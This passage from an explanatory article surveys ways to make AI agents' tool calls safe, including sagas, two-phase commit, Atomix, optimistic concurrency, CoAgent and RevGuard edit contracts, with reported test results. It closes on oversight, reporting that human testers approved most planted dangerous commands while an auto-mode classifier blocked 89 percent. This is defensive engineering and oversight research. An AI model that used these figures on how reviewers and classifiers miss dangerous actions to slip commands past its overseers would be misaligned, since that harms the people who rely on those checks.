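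Knowing the outcome of each call still leaves the question of what to do when the fourth call of a job fails after three have succeeded. The usual answer dates from Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*. They were concerned with database transactions that run for hours and hold up everybody else's work. A saga divides such a transaction into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ. Each step is an ordinary transaction that commits immediately, and it comes with a compensating transaction C that offsets it. The system guarantees that one of two sequences will run:

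T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

or

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

In the second sequence, the saga stops after step j and the compensations run in reverse order. The ledger job would look like this:

| Step | Compensation |
|---|---|
| T₁: subtract 1,200 from Travel | C₁: add 1,200 to Travel |
| T₂: add 1,200 to Equipment | C₂: subtract 1,200 from Equipment |
| T₃: update the report | C₃: update the report again from the corrected ledger |
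| T₄: e-mail the budget holder | none |

If the workbook is locked and T₃ fails, the system runs C₂ and then C₁. (C₃ would have to run after both of them to pick up the restored balances, so a strict saga would instead save the report's old figures and write those back.) The e-mail needs no compensation because it comes last, so no later step can fail. A saga can therefore include only one irreversible action, and it must come at the end.

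Sagas give up isolation because each step commits by itself. Between T₁ and T₂, other people and sagas can read the wrong total of 11,800 euros and act on it, and compensation doesn't undo those actions. Garcia-Molina and Salem require compensation only to undo a step's effect in meaning, not to restore the database to its earlier state. If a step reserves an airline seat, for example, its compensation subtracts one from the current number of reservations, which keeps any bookings made in the meantime.

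Undoing a step "in meaning" can require decisions that no log contains. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) gives the example of a customer who returns goods to a shop. The sale may have triggered an order for new stock and put the customer on a mailing list. The shop's policy determines whether to cancel the order, whether to keep the address, and whether to give a refund or store credit.

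A compensation can also fail. Korth and colleagues require a compensation to finish once it starts, since aborting it would make no sense. But a compensation with a bug may fail every time. Garcia-Molina and Salem point out that the system then can't complete the saga or abort it. They suggest providing a second compensation that works differently, or having a programmer repair the first by hand, which they call inelegant but practical. The saga holds no locks while it waits. Restate, which makes software for long-running workflows, advises writing compensations so they can safely run twice.

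Computer maker Oxide warns its engineers that if a step of a saga fails, the system runs the compensations for the earlier steps but not for the failed one, on the assumption that it did nothing. If a tool call creates a supplier's record and then fails to add the bank details, the half-finished record stays behind. Each step must therefore be atomic, which brings back the problem of unreliable tool calls.

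A database's usual log isn't enough to recover a saga after a crash. Ordinary rollback restores old values, but a saga undoes its steps by running programs, called compensations, which must also survive the crash. Garcia-Molina and Salem propose storing each compensation in the database before its step commits. The same rule makes sense for agents, because if the system waits until something has gone wrong to ask the model how to undo it, the information needed may be gone.

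A saga doesn't need to undo completed steps if every step will eventually succeed after enough attempts, as when a bank calculates interest on thousands of accounts. After an interruption, the system can restart at the interrupted step. Agents can do this only when the remaining steps still make sense.

### Compensations written by a language model

Nobody can write the compensations in advance without knowing what steps the agent will take. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) has a language model write them. In its example, a person approves a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne with a $5,000 budget. For each of the five bookings, the system then creates one agent to make it and another to reverse it.

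Before the system treats a booking as committed, a separate validation agent checks, for instance, that the total stays within the budget and that the hotels cover every night. If a booking fails, a coordinator looks up which other bookings depend on it, runs their compensations in reverse order and tries to replan that part of the trip. It goes back to the person only if no new plan meets the requirements.

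In March 2025, Chang and Geng tested something narrower by giving four planning puzzles to Claude 3.7, DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o and o1. In one, a driver has to collect wedding guests from an airport, and an accident at one o'clock triples nearby travel times. DeepSeek R1's new plan had the driver set off for the airport just after one, although he had already arrived at 12:40. SagaLLM keeps completed steps in a log outside the model's context, so the model can't rewrite them when it makes a new plan.

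These examples support keeping such a log, but they provide little evidence about compensation. The puzzles were scheduling exercises, and no agent made a real booking and then cancelled it. Chang and Geng describe individual failures without giving success rates, and newer models probably solve such puzzles more reliably. Chang and Geng also leave formal verification of compensation code written by models to future work. Until such code is verified, a wrong compensation could do more damage than the failed job.

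### Services that can make a promise

A saga acts first and repairs later. Two-phase commit, the standard method for a transaction across several databases, has every participant make a promise before any of them commits:

1. A coordinator asks each database whether it can commit its part.
2. A database that answers yes first saves the changes on disk and keeps the affected data locked. After a crash it can still either commit or abort.
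3. If every answer is yes, the coordinator writes the decision to its own disk and tells the databases to commit. If any answer is no, they all abort.

In two-phase commit, as with a write-ahead log, one write decides whether the whole transaction commits. But once a database has replied that it is ready to commit, it can no longer commit or abort on its own. If the coordinator crashes at that point, the data stays locked until the coordinator recovers. *Sagas*, an essay on the saga pattern, notes that holding locks this way is hard to sustain for long jobs that cross company boundaries. For example, an airline is unlikely to let another company's agent lock its seats while the agent's model generates a response.

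Try-confirm-cancel replaces the lock with a reservation. In the "try" phase, the airline holds one seat and the hotel holds one room, while other customers can still book the rest. If both reservations succeed, the caller confirms them. Otherwise, it cancels. In Oracle's *Try-Confirm/Cancel Transaction Protocol*, each service returns a web address that represents the reservation, so the caller can refer to it later. Card payments often work similarly. For example, a hotel reserves an amount on the card and collects it at the end of the stay.

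Pardon and Pautasso show in *Atomic Distributed Transactions* that the method needs no change to HTTP, the protocol that web services already use, but the services must offer all three operations. There is also a small risk if reservations expire, because the caller might confirm the flight and then lose its connection until after the hotel has released the room. Some actions, such as delivering an email, can't be reserved first and confirmed later.

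### How Atomix decides when to commit

Mohammadi and colleagues designed Atomix for tools that offer none of this cooperation. Each tool gets an adapter, a short piece of code that tells Atomix which resources a call reads or changes, whether anyone can undo it, and how. A job then goes through these stages:

1. Atomix opens a transaction and gives it a number, called an epoch, that fixes its place in the order of work.
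2. As the agent makes calls, Atomix records every resource that it reads or changes. For each one that it reads, Atomix also notes the current version.
3. When every call has returned or been cancelled, the orchestrator seals the transaction. If the agent then tries to read or change anything else as part of it, Atomix aborts the transaction.
4. Atomix waits until earlier work on the same resources has finished.
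5. It checks whether anything the agent read has changed since. If so, it aborts the transaction and schedules another attempt. It can also run a rule check supplied by the user.
6. It commits the transaction, which makes the changes final and releases any messages it has held back.

The wait in stage 4 follows a precise rule. A sealed transaction T may commit only when

frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every r in R(T).

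Here R(T) is the set of resources that T has read or changed, and e(T) is the highest epoch among those reads and changes. Each resource r has its own frontier, a number that only goes up. The orchestrator may raise the frontier to e only after every transaction on r with an epoch below e has committed or aborted.

Suppose the expense correction has epoch 12, and another agent with epoch 11 is still working on the same ledger. The ledger's frontier is at 11, so the correction waits. When the other agent finishes, the orchestrator raises the frontier to 12 and the correction can go ahead. An agent with epoch 10 that is working only on the payroll doesn't delay the correction. Transactions can't wait for each other in a circle, because each waits only for transactions with lower epochs.

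The version check in stage 5 is still necessary because the other agent may change the Travel balance after the correction reads it. The correction would then be using an outdated figure, even if it waited for that agent to finish.

What happens to an individual call depends on its class of effect:

| Class | Example | While the job runs | On commit | On abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Database update, refundable booking | Takes effect at once | Becomes final | Atomix runs the compensation |
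| Bufferable | Writing a local file | Atomix keeps the change in a private area | Atomix applies it | Atomix discards it |
| Irreversible | E-mail, bank transfer | Atomix holds the call back | Atomix sends it | Atomix discards it |

An optional fourth class covers services that recognise idempotency keys, such as some payment systems. Atomix treats these calls as reversible but doesn't require a special compensation for them.

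Reversible effects have the same weakness as the steps of a saga, because people outside Atomix can see them before the commit. If a compensation fails, Atomix labels the effect "unresolved" so that an operator can deal with it. Even a successful compensation may not undo everything, as when cancelling a booking incurs a fee.

### How well Atomix worked

Mohammadi and colleagues compared Atomix with their own versions of older methods. In the main test of recovery, GPT-4.1 handled customer requests for an online shop while the test software made 10 or 30 percent of the tool calls go wrong. A task counted as a clean success only if the final state was right and contained no duplicates or leftovers. A second test, with 500 attempts per method, counted e-mails sent for invalid jobs.

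In the combined test, four simulated agents competed for two orders, and faults occurred between the change to an order and its confirmation. A run counted as clean if it had no broken rules, outdated writes, duplicates or wrongly sent confirmations.

| Method | Clean success on shop tasks, 10% / 30% faults | Invalid e-mails sent, of 500 | Clean runs in the combined test, 10% / 30% faults |
|---|---|---|---|
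| Atomix | 73% / 57% | 0 | 84% / 65% |
| Restoring a checkpoint and replaying | 63% / 53% | 200 | 63% / 25% |
| Try-confirm-cancel | 40% / 3% | 0 | 79% / 63% |
| Saga | 37% / 7% | 400 | 68% / 24% |
| Locks with a log and rollback | 33% / 3% | 0 | 70% / 24% |
| Optimistic concurrency control | 23% / 7% | (not tested) | 82% / 62% |
| One lock for the whole job | (not tested) | (not tested) | 81% / 62% |
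| No protection | 27% / 0% | 500 | 67% / 17% |

On the shop tasks with 30 percent faults, Atomix and checkpoint replay did far better than the other methods, but they differed from each other by one task out of 30. In a longer comparison with 10 percent faults and 114 runs each, they scored 58.8 and 53.5 percent. Neither difference is statistically significant. In tests on desktop programs with 30 percent faults, they scored 37.0 and 37.1 percent.

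The low scores of the other methods should be interpreted with some caution. A version of Atomix without frontiers also fell to 3 percent, which is odd because the shop tasks ran mostly one at a time, so frontiers had little to put in order. That version may have lacked other parts of the recovery process. When faults came in bursts instead of independently, the agent with no protection reached 60 percent, compared with 67 percent for Atomix.

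The tests also differ in which fault produced the larger gap between Atomix and sagas. On the shop tasks, when the only fault was replies lost after the action at a rate of 10 percent, Atomix scored 63 percent and sagas 43. When the only fault was requests delivered twice, Atomix scored 67 percent, sagas 70 and no protection 73. A simpler simulation with 30 percent faults showed the opposite pattern. Both methods recovered in 98 percent of runs with lost replies, but with duplicate requests Atomix scored 100 percent and sagas 17.

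A saga can't take back an e-mail, and an agent restored from a checkpoint may send it again. In the e-mail test, the methods that held messages until commit sent no invalid ones, and in a matching test all the methods delivered the 500 valid e-mails. Atomix's only advantage here over try-confirm-cancel and locks with a log was that it needed less code, about 17 lines per tool instead of roughly 50 and 30. But when the researchers deliberately gave the e-mail tool the wrong class, Atomix sent 300 of the 500 invalid messages.

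### Competing agents and combined faults

In the contention test, four agents worked on the same order, some trying to cancel it and others trying to change its address. Without protection, they broke the rule against changing a cancelled order 4.97 times per run. Locking each call separately only reduced this to 4.91, because an agent released the lock between reading the order and acting on it. Atomix had no violations in 100 runs. It also had none when GPT-4o mini did the planning, with four or eight agents.

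One lock for the whole job also prevented violations, but it made agents wait 112 milliseconds on average. They waited 45 milliseconds even when they were working on different orders. With 64 agents and a single lock for everything, the wait reached 2.4 seconds. Atomix's measured wait was zero, but that excludes the time spent repeating work after an outdated read. If an agent has to call a language model again, repeating the work could take longer than waiting for a lock.

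Removing either Atomix's recording of reads or its check for outdated reads brought violations back to almost five per run. Using one frontier for all resources, instead of one for each, still produced no violations but increased the wait to 113 milliseconds.

In the combined test, Atomix, try-confirm-cancel, optimistic concurrency control and one lock for the whole job were statistically tied. Mohammadi and colleagues argue that Atomix is the best choice because each of the others leads to more waiting, more rejected changes or more code. In a smaller version of the test with GPT-4o mini, 93 percent of runs were clean with try-confirm-cancel and 90 percent with Atomix, which was also a statistical tie.

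All of these faults were artificial, and the researchers say they set the fault rates to stress the system, not to estimate how often real tools fail. The models are also old. The newest was GPT-5 from August 2025, used for tests on websites, and most of the main results come from GPT-4.1 or from simulations without a language model. Newer models may recover better by themselves, which would reduce the benefit of adding protection. But they still can't reverse a sent e-mail, so the reason for holding e-mails back applies to them too.

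Atomix adds only about 8 microseconds per step, but it relies on people describing every tool correctly. When the descriptions listed too few resources, it allowed 66 rule violations in 200 trials. Listing too many caused no violations, because it only makes agents wait more often. Atomix also doesn't check whether a change is valid. In one test it committed all 22 invalid changes, but it committed none after the researchers added a rule check.

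### Why several irreversible actions can't be atomic

Suppose the expense job also has to pay the laptop's supplier. Atomix can hold the payment and the e-mail until everything else is ready, but then it must release them one after the other. The mail server may reject the message after the money has gone or, if the e-mail goes first, the bank may refuse a payment that the budget holder now believes has happened.

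Sending both requests at the same time wouldn't help, because the bank and the mail server can each accept or reject independently. Two-phase commit and try-confirm-cancel solve this by getting a guarantee from each service that it will accept, before either one acts. Software outside the services can't give that guarantee for them. It can retry a failed request, but this works only if the obstacle is temporary. Mohammadi and colleagues describe this limit for any layer above the tools and note that it also applies to sagas. Cordon has the same limit because it also works from outside the services.

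When one irreversible action succeeds and a later one keeps failing, Atomix stops after a limited number of attempts and records which effects went out and which did not. The order of release therefore matters: if the payment goes first and the e-mail fails, someone can still tell the budget holder by phone.

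## How can an agent avoid overwriting other people's work?

Every call in the ledger job can succeed and the result can still be wrong if somebody else changes the ledger while the agent is working. The table shows the order of events when a colleague books the train ticket from the earlier example:

| Time | What happens | Travel balance in the ledger | Travel balance in the agent's context |
|---|---|---|---|
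| 10:00:00 | The agent reads the balance | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 10:00:25 | The colleague adds a ticket for 300 euros | 8,300 | 8,000 |
| 10:00:40 | The agent subtracts 1,200 from 8,000 and writes the result | 6,800 | 6,800 |

The balance should be 7,100 euros, but the total no longer includes the ticket, and neither the agent nor the colleague gets an error message. *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues, 1995) calls this a lost update: one transaction reads an item, a second updates it, and the first then writes a value based on what it read earlier.

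The agent's last step relied on a stale read, because the balance was no longer 8,000. Stale reads can also do damage when nothing is overwritten. In an example from *Position*, one agent reads a file of shared functions and writes a program that calls one of them, while another agent renames that function. The program then doesn't run.

People make these mistakes too, but agents are more prone to them because they pause for longer between reading and writing, and several agents often work on the same files. In *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026), four agents wrote to the same record at once without protection and silently overwrote each other's work in all 20 trials.

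For a running balance, the tool can simply subtract 1,200 from the balance the database holds at that moment, instead of writing a result that the agent calculated earlier. The ledger then ends at 7,100. The tool still needs an idempotency key in case the agent repeats the call. This method works only for numbers that people add to and subtract from, so it doesn't help an agent that is rewriting a paragraph.

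### Locking each call, or the whole job

A lock makes other people wait until its holder releases it. Suppose the ledger tool locks the Travel row during each call. The agent locks the row, reads 8,000 and releases it. The colleague then locks it, adds the ticket and releases it. The agent locks it again and writes 6,800. This erases the ticket even though every lock worked, because nothing protected the row between the agent's two calls. Locking each call barely helped in the Atomix contention test for the same reason.

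Putting the read and the write into one database transaction may not be enough either. Berenson and colleagues show that lost updates can still happen under "Read Committed", an isolation level that many databases offer and PostgreSQL uses by default.

A lock that lasts from the first read until the commit prevents the lost update, but the colleague then can't book the ticket until the agent has finished, which may take minutes or hours. When Lyu and colleagues ran pairs of agents with such locks, the pairs finished only 4 percent faster than if the agents had worked one after the other. Deadlocks were frequent because both agents started by reading widely, and each then needed to change something that the other had locked for reading.

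Most of this waiting for locks is unnecessary. *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control* (Kung and Robinson, 1981) gives the example of two programs that each use one record, picked at random from *n*. They pick the same record, and so need a lock, only about once in every *n* transactions.

A milder kind of lock is an advisory claim on a file. In *AgentRoom* (Cho and Lee, 2026), an agent announces which file it will write, and the system rejects a second claim on the same file, but an agent that ignores the claim can still write. Cho and Lee had pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents build accounting software. With claims, messages and a shared folder, the pairs scored 0.67 out of 1 for quality, compared with 0.54 for a single agent. Pairs that worked in separate folders scored 0.46, because the software that combined their files kept only the newer version of each, and one agent's main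 file replaced the other's without warning. A language model gave the scores, and each figure for pairs comes from 14 runs or fewer. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the claims.

### Checking for changes at commit

Kung and Robinson's own method uses no locks during the work. They call it "optimistic" because it relies on the hope that conflicts will be rare. A transaction has three phases:

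1. In the read phase, the program reads whatever it likes, and its changes go into private copies. The system records the read set (everything the program has read) and the write set (everything it intends to change).
2. In the validation phase, the system checks whether anybody has changed anything in the read set since the transaction started.
3. If nobody has, the write phase replaces the originals with the private copies. Otherwise, the system discards the copies and the program starts again.

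The system numbers transactions as they commit. If the agent starts after transaction *s* and reaches validation after transaction *f*, it may commit only if

W(t) ∩ R = ∅ for every t from s + 1 to f.

Here W(t) is the write set of transaction t, R is the agent's read set, and the formula means that the two sets share no items. Suppose the last commit before the agent starts is number 40 and the colleague's ticket is number 41. W(41) contains the Travel balance, which is also in R, so the agent has to start again. This time it reads 8,300 and writes 7,100. In the simplest version of the method, nobody else can commit between the agent's check and its write, because the check would miss that change.

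The colleague no longer has to wait while the agent works out its changes, but the agent may have to do its work twice. Repeating the work takes little computation for a short database program but a lot for a language model. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, pairs of agents using optimistic checks with restarts were 7 percent slower than agents working one after the other and used 83 percent more tokens.

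An agent working on a busy ledger could also restart repeatedly. Kung and Robinson let a transaction that keeps failing run once with the whole database locked. They also assumed that very long read phases would be rare, but an agent that works for an hour would have one. Their system keeps only the most recent write sets, and a transaction that started before the oldest of them fails automatically.

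Many systems use version numbers instead of write sets. Each row or file has a number that goes up with every change, and a write succeeds only if the number hasn't changed since the writer read it. For files, a hash (a short code computed from the contents) can do the same job. *StagedWorkspace* (2026) describes a workspace that stores the hash of the version each proposed edit started from. If the file has changed since, the edit waits for the agent or a reviewer to reconcile it with the new version.

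*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to programming. Its system, STORM, rejects an agent's write if any file the agent has read has since changed, even if the file it wants to write has not. STORM then sends the agent the current contents of the file it wanted to write and a list of what is out of date. It also briefly reserves the file for that agent, so two agents can't keep invalidating each other's work.

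In the main test, four agents filled in missing code in 16 Python projects. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agents passed an average of 82.5 percent of each project's tests using STORM and 63.8 percent when each had its own Git working tree. A single agent scored 66.4 percent, though with fewer steps in total. With Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro, STORM still beat separate working trees but scored 4.8 and 2.0 points below the single agent. STORM came first with all three models when Liu and colleagues counted every test equally, which gives large projects more weight.

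### Who keeps the version number, and what the check compares

The software around the model should keep the version number. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the model supplies it instead. Small models proposed actions such as restarting a job or revoking somebody's access, and stated the version they had seen. Phi-4-mini gave the wrong number in 43.7 percent of its proposals. If it saw version 17 but wrote 18, and somebody else's change had just moved the row to version 18, the check would pass when it should fail. Across three models, 4.9 percent of decisions led to an unsafe write when the model supplied the number, and none did when the software recorded it. Stronger models probably copy numbers more reliably, but there is no reason to depend on that.

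Version checks also stop harmless edits. If a colleague adds a comment to the Travel row, the version goes up even though the balance is the same. When the researchers made only harmless changes in a PostgreSQL test, the version check still blocked the agent's write 80 percent of the time. A check of the conditions that the action depends on, such as "the laptop is still booked under Travel", blocked none of the writes. But somebody has to list those conditions. The researchers added five hazards that their list did not cover, and the check missed all five.

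For an agent that changes a few rows of a ledger, the version check seems the better default, because a false alarm only makes the agent retry, while a forgotten condition can leave a wrong balance that nobody notices.

### Two edits that are each fine but break a rule together

In the earlier example of a database branch, an agent added 800 euros to Equipment while a colleague added 700 to Travel. Each edit alone kept the total within its 14,000-euro limit, but the two together exceeded it. The same can happen without branches if the agent and the colleague both check the total before either writes. Berenson and colleagues call this pattern write skew.

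In the notation of *A Critique of Snapshot Isolation* (2024), the sequence is

r1[x] r1[y] r2[x] r2[y] w1[x] w2[y] c1 c2

where r, w and c stand for read, write and commit, the digit identifies the transaction, and x and y are the two balances.

Some databases miss this because they compare only what transactions write. Under snapshot isolation, each transaction works from a snapshot taken when it started, and it aborts only if another transaction has since changed an item that it also changes. That prevents lost updates, but it misses this conflict because the two transactions write to different balances. Kung and Robinson's check catches it because the agent read the Travel balance to work out the total.

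An agent can avoid overwriting other people's work only if the record of what it read is complete. Khan's system, S-Bus, builds that record from the agents' requests to a server. In one workload, the requests made during a single step covered only 26.1 percent of the reads behind that step. Keeping the record for the whole session raised coverage to 99.8 percent of what the agents reported using. The agents overstated their use, though, so Khan puts the true coverage below 70 percent.

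Automatic merging doesn't help with write skew either. The software in AgentRoom merges simultaneous edits character by character, so nobody's typing disappears. But if two agents define the same function in incompatible ways, both definitions stay in the file and the program breaks. Khan also tried S-Bus on agents writing one shared text. A language model judged that all of the texts contradicted themselves when the system preserved every contribution, compared with 85.6 percent when each write replaced the one before.

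A better remedy is to check the combined result before sharing it. *Aegis OS* (2026) describes a system that brings other agents' latest edits into the agent's private copy and can then run a test command there, such as a compiler. If the test fails, the shared files stay unchanged and the agent gets the error message.

### CoAgent: notify the agent and let it repair

Restarting throws away everything an agent has done, even if only one step depended on the outdated value. Lyu and colleagues built CoAgent to avoid this waste. Their main example uses a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that runs a company's services. Agent A has to find and repair services running a faulty version of their software. Agent B has to set up a test copy of one service, with the same version as the original.

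B reads the version before A repairs it, and A lists the services before B's copy exists. Both agents report success, but the test copy has the faulty version and will receive live traffic at the next release. If they had worked one after the other, in either order, the copy would have had the right version.

CoAgent puts the agents in a fixed order before they start. The result should be the same as if they had worked one at a time in that order, although they actually work simultaneously. Three rules bring this about:

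- When an agent reads something, it sees the changes made by agents before it in the order, but not by those after it.
- If an agent changes something that a later agent has already read, CoAgent notifies the later agent. That agent's model decides whether the change affects its plan, and redoes only the steps that depended on the old value.
- If an agent's change comes too late, after a later agent has already changed the same thing, CoAgent normally undoes the later agent's change, applies the earlier agent's, and notifies the later agent.

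Suppose the agent correcting the ledger comes first and an agent writing a monthly report comes second. The report agent reads the Travel balance of 8,000 euros, and then the correction lowers it to 6,800. The report agent gets a notification and replaces one figure in the report.

Notifications go only from earlier agents to later ones. Without that restriction, two agents could trigger each other forever. For example, if one has to set x to half of y and the other y to half of x, every change by one prompts the other to recalculate.

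CoAgent can undo changes because every tool that makes changes has three parts. The "prepare" part saves what an undo would need, the "exec" part makes the change, and the "reverse" part restores the earlier state. For a tool that deletes a database, the prepare part saves the database's structure and rows. CoAgent deletes the saved data when the agent commits, so this data doesn't replace a backup.

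Writing such tools by hand would be a lot of work, so a separate agent called the ToolSmith writes them on request. It is allowed to inspect the system but not change it. Starting with no tools, it built 25 over 71 troubleshooting tasks. Agents using these tools completed 63 of the tasks, compared with 45 for agents that typed commands freely.

Some actions, such as sending an e-mail or making a payment, can't be undone. CoAgent rejects these calls until every earlier agent has committed, so the report agent can't e-mail a Travel figure that the correction is about to change. But the rule covers only the order of the agents, so the first agent can send its e-mail immediately, even if the rest of its job then fails. It still needs an outbox or another form of staging.

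### How well CoAgent worked

Lyu and colleagues ran ten pairs of conflicting tasks, with ten trials for each method. The table gives the average speed over all ten pairs, and the time and result for the test-copy example:

| Method | Average speed (one agent at a time = 1) | Time for the test-copy example | Version of the test copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 1 | 50.2 seconds | right |
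| No coordination | about 1.5 | 31.8 seconds | faulty |
| Locks held until commit | 1.04 | 53.1 seconds | right |
| Optimistic checks with restarts | 0.93 | 63.7 seconds | right |
| CoAgent | 1.4 | 32.8 seconds | right |

Without coordination, 13 percent of all trials ended in a correct state. CoAgent came within about 5 percent of the accuracy of running one agent at a time, and used 15 percent more tokens. In the test-copy example, Agent B learned of the repair and corrected one setting, which took 6.4 seconds. With optimistic checks, Agent B threw away about 32 seconds of work and started again.

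The remaining errors came from the model. In 5 of CoAgent's 100 trials, an agent misjudged whether a notification mattered. Lyu and colleagues argue formally that the result always matches the fixed order, provided agents judge their notifications correctly. A database check doesn't depend on the agents' judgment. The trials used DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap model, and a stronger one would probably make fewer such mistakes. For a company's accounts, though, even a 1 percent error rate on conflicting edits would be a reason to prefer a restart.

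CoAgent also assumes that every change goes through its tools. If a colleague types directly into the ledger, CoAgent doesn't include his change in the order or notify the agents of it. The tests involved pairs of agents and no people.

### Edit contracts

An agent can preserve a colleague's edits and still fail to make the edit the user requested. The edit contracts in OfficeEditBench checked for this, but the testers used them to grade finished files. *REVGUARD* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combines a version check with a contract that stops a bad edit before it takes effect.

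They define a contract as C = (v, R, W, A, B, P):

- v is the base version, the state of the documents that the contract applies to.
- R and W are the read set and the write set.
- A is the set of files that the edit may change, which must include everything in W.
- B is the change budget, the largest number of lines that may change.
- P is a list of exact fragments of text that must survive.

One test task was to change a paper's title from "A Baseline Paper" to "A Transaction-Safe Paper". Its contract allowed changes to one file and at most two lines, and required the author's name and two section labels to stay. If a co-author revised a section after the agent had read the file, and the agent then tried to write back its old copy of the whole file, the version check would stop it. If the agent tried to delete a protected label, the check against the list of required fragments would block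 the edit.

Users don't write such contracts, so RevGuard produces them in three steps. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5 in the tests, reads the instruction and the documents and proposes a contract. A different model, GPT-5 mini, reviews the proposal and suggests corrections. An ordinary program then finalizes the contract. It removes redundant restrictions and any that would block the requested change, and it checks that every protected fragment occurs in the documents. After staging an edit, the editing agent can't loosen the contract.

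Before committing, the agent must request a preview, in which RevGuard compares the staged edit with the contract. If the edit passes, RevGuard gives the preview an identifier computed from the base version, the contract and the exact staged text. The commit needs the same identifier, and it fails if the documents have changed in the meantime.

Any change to the staged text therefore requires a new preview, which rules out the flaw that Arslan found in Janus's approvals.

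### How well RevGuard worked

The main test had 144 runs covering 12 editing tasks on documents in LaTeX, a typesetting language that scientists use. In each task, the test software planted a fault, such as a deleted citation or a change to an unrelated file, while the agent was working. None of these faults reached the final documents, and the agents completed the requested edit in 136 runs.

Model-written contracts did no worse than contracts written by the people who designed the tasks. Agents succeeded in 46 of 48 episodes with a model-written contract, whether or not a second model had reviewed it, and in 44 of 48 with a human-written one. A very strict contract can block a legitimate edit. Writing and reviewing a contract cost about one cent per episode, out of roughly eight cents in total.

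A larger test compared five methods on 30 new tasks, with three editing models and two repeats, which makes 900 runs. After a reviewer asked for it, Chen and colleagues added Git's three-way merge on the same tasks:

| Method | Tasks completed | Planted faults committed |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the whole file | 8 of 179 | 0 |
| Patch without protection | 46 of 180 | 132 |
| Patch tied to the original content | 57 of 180 | 120 |
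| Git three-way merge | 53 of 180 | 123 |
| Contract from one model | 161 of 180 (89 percent) | 0 |
| Contract reviewed by a second model | 151 of 180 (84 percent) | 0 |

The second model's review made some contracts more accurate, mostly by removing unnecessary restrictions. But it didn't help agents complete more tasks, so it isn't clearly worth having.

Agents reached the Git merge in 176 of the 180 episodes, and the files merged without a conflict every time. In the 36 episodes that tested only simultaneous edits, Git kept both people's work and every task succeeded. In the other 144, where the planted fault was an unauthorised or destructive change, only 17 succeeded and all 123 faults got through. Git protects well against lost updates, at least when people edit different parts of a file, but a clean merge doesn't show that the edit was right, because Git compares texts and has no information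 about what the user asked for.

### How much the RevGuard results prove

The fault counts don't show how often agents damage documents, because the researchers planted the faults. They chose faults that they knew a contract could describe, and RevGuard's preview gave the agent a chance to notice and repair them, while the Git method had no such step. Zero faults in 144 episodes would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 2 percent even if the episodes were independent, and the evidence is weaker still because they were repeated runs of only 12 tasks.

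Chen and colleagues also registered their criteria for the 900-run test in advance, as a series of gates to pass in order. One gate required every reviewed contract to be complete. In one of the 180 cases, the reviewing model twice produced a request to protect a fragment that was not in the document, so RevGuard stopped before the agent could edit anything. Stopping was safe but failed the gate, so the researchers call the test formally inconclusive and its results descriptive. A repaired version then produced a valid contract in all 48 episodes of a separate test, but the faulty request didn't come up again, so the repair was barely tested.

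The editing models were GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are all small and not recent. Stronger models would probably complete more tasks with any of the methods. All the edits were short changes to LaTeX files, where counting lines and protecting exact phrases works well. A workbook would need a contract written in terms of cells and formulas, and nobody has shown that models can write such contracts as reliably.

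An edit can also meet every term of its contract and still be wrong. In the test of the repaired version, one agent was supposed to change a section heading but instead changed the same words in a comment above it, which doesn't appear in the finished document. RevGuard committed the edit because the agent had changed only the two lines that the contract allowed and had left every protected fragment intact.

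## Can reviewing the changes catch a bad edit?

RevGuard committed the edit to the wrong line because no term of the contract ruled it out. A person who looked at the change would probably have noticed that the heading was still the same. Reviewers usually look at a diff, a list of the differences between two versions of an artifact, and how much they notice depends a lot on the kind of diff.

### Three diffs of one formula

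Suppose an expense sheet lists a train ticket (300 euros), a laptop (1,200), a hotel (450) and a monitor (280) in cells B2 to B5. Cell B6 adds them up, B7 holds the budget of 2,000 euros, and B8 subtracts the total from the budget. While tidying the sheet, an agent changes one digit of the formula in B6.

| Kind of diff | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Line by line | `=SUM(B2:B5)` became `=SUM(B2:B4)` |
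| Structural | Cell B6: the sum no longer includes B5 (monitor). No other cell was edited. |
| By consequence | Total: 2,230 became 1,950. Left in the budget: −230 became 50. |

The first version looks like a typo correction, and a reviewer with forty other lines to read could easily skip it. The third version shows the team's budget going from 230 euros overspent to 50 euros left.

A structural diff compares an artifact's parts. In a database, these are rows, matched by their keys. In code, they are the branches of a syntax tree, which represents a program's statements and expressions without their layout. Reformatting a JavaScript file can therefore change every line but leave the tree unchanged. A diff by consequence takes more work because a program has to recalculate the workbook or run the code before and after the edit.

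Comparing only values also misses some changes. If an agent replaces a formula with the number it currently produces, no value changes until the source data does. *RubricCraft* (2026), a study of grading criteria, describes a harmless edit that also left the value unchanged. While repairing a financial workbook, an agent replaced a typed-in rate with a reference to the debt schedule, and both versions give 0.053. A checker that compared formulas failed the workbook over 46 of the 4,436 cells that were supposed to stay the same, although all 21 requested corrections were right. A grader working from written criteria gave it full marks. It makes sense to check both formulas and values, as *DUET* (2026) instructs its model grader for Excel tasks to do, starting from a cell-by-cell diff.

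### How often people reject a dangerous request

Many agents ask for permission before they act, and users nearly always give it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts in Claude Code. That rate alone is weak evidence that users miss bad edits, since most of the commands were probably harmless.

An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more informative. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment, without being told what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) rejected it. Anthropic also gave the commands to the classifier behind its "auto mode", a model that decides in the user's place whether a command may run. It blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent. The published counts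 imply this overlap:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, so the people would have added almost nothing. The share of dangerous commands they rejected also fell, from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

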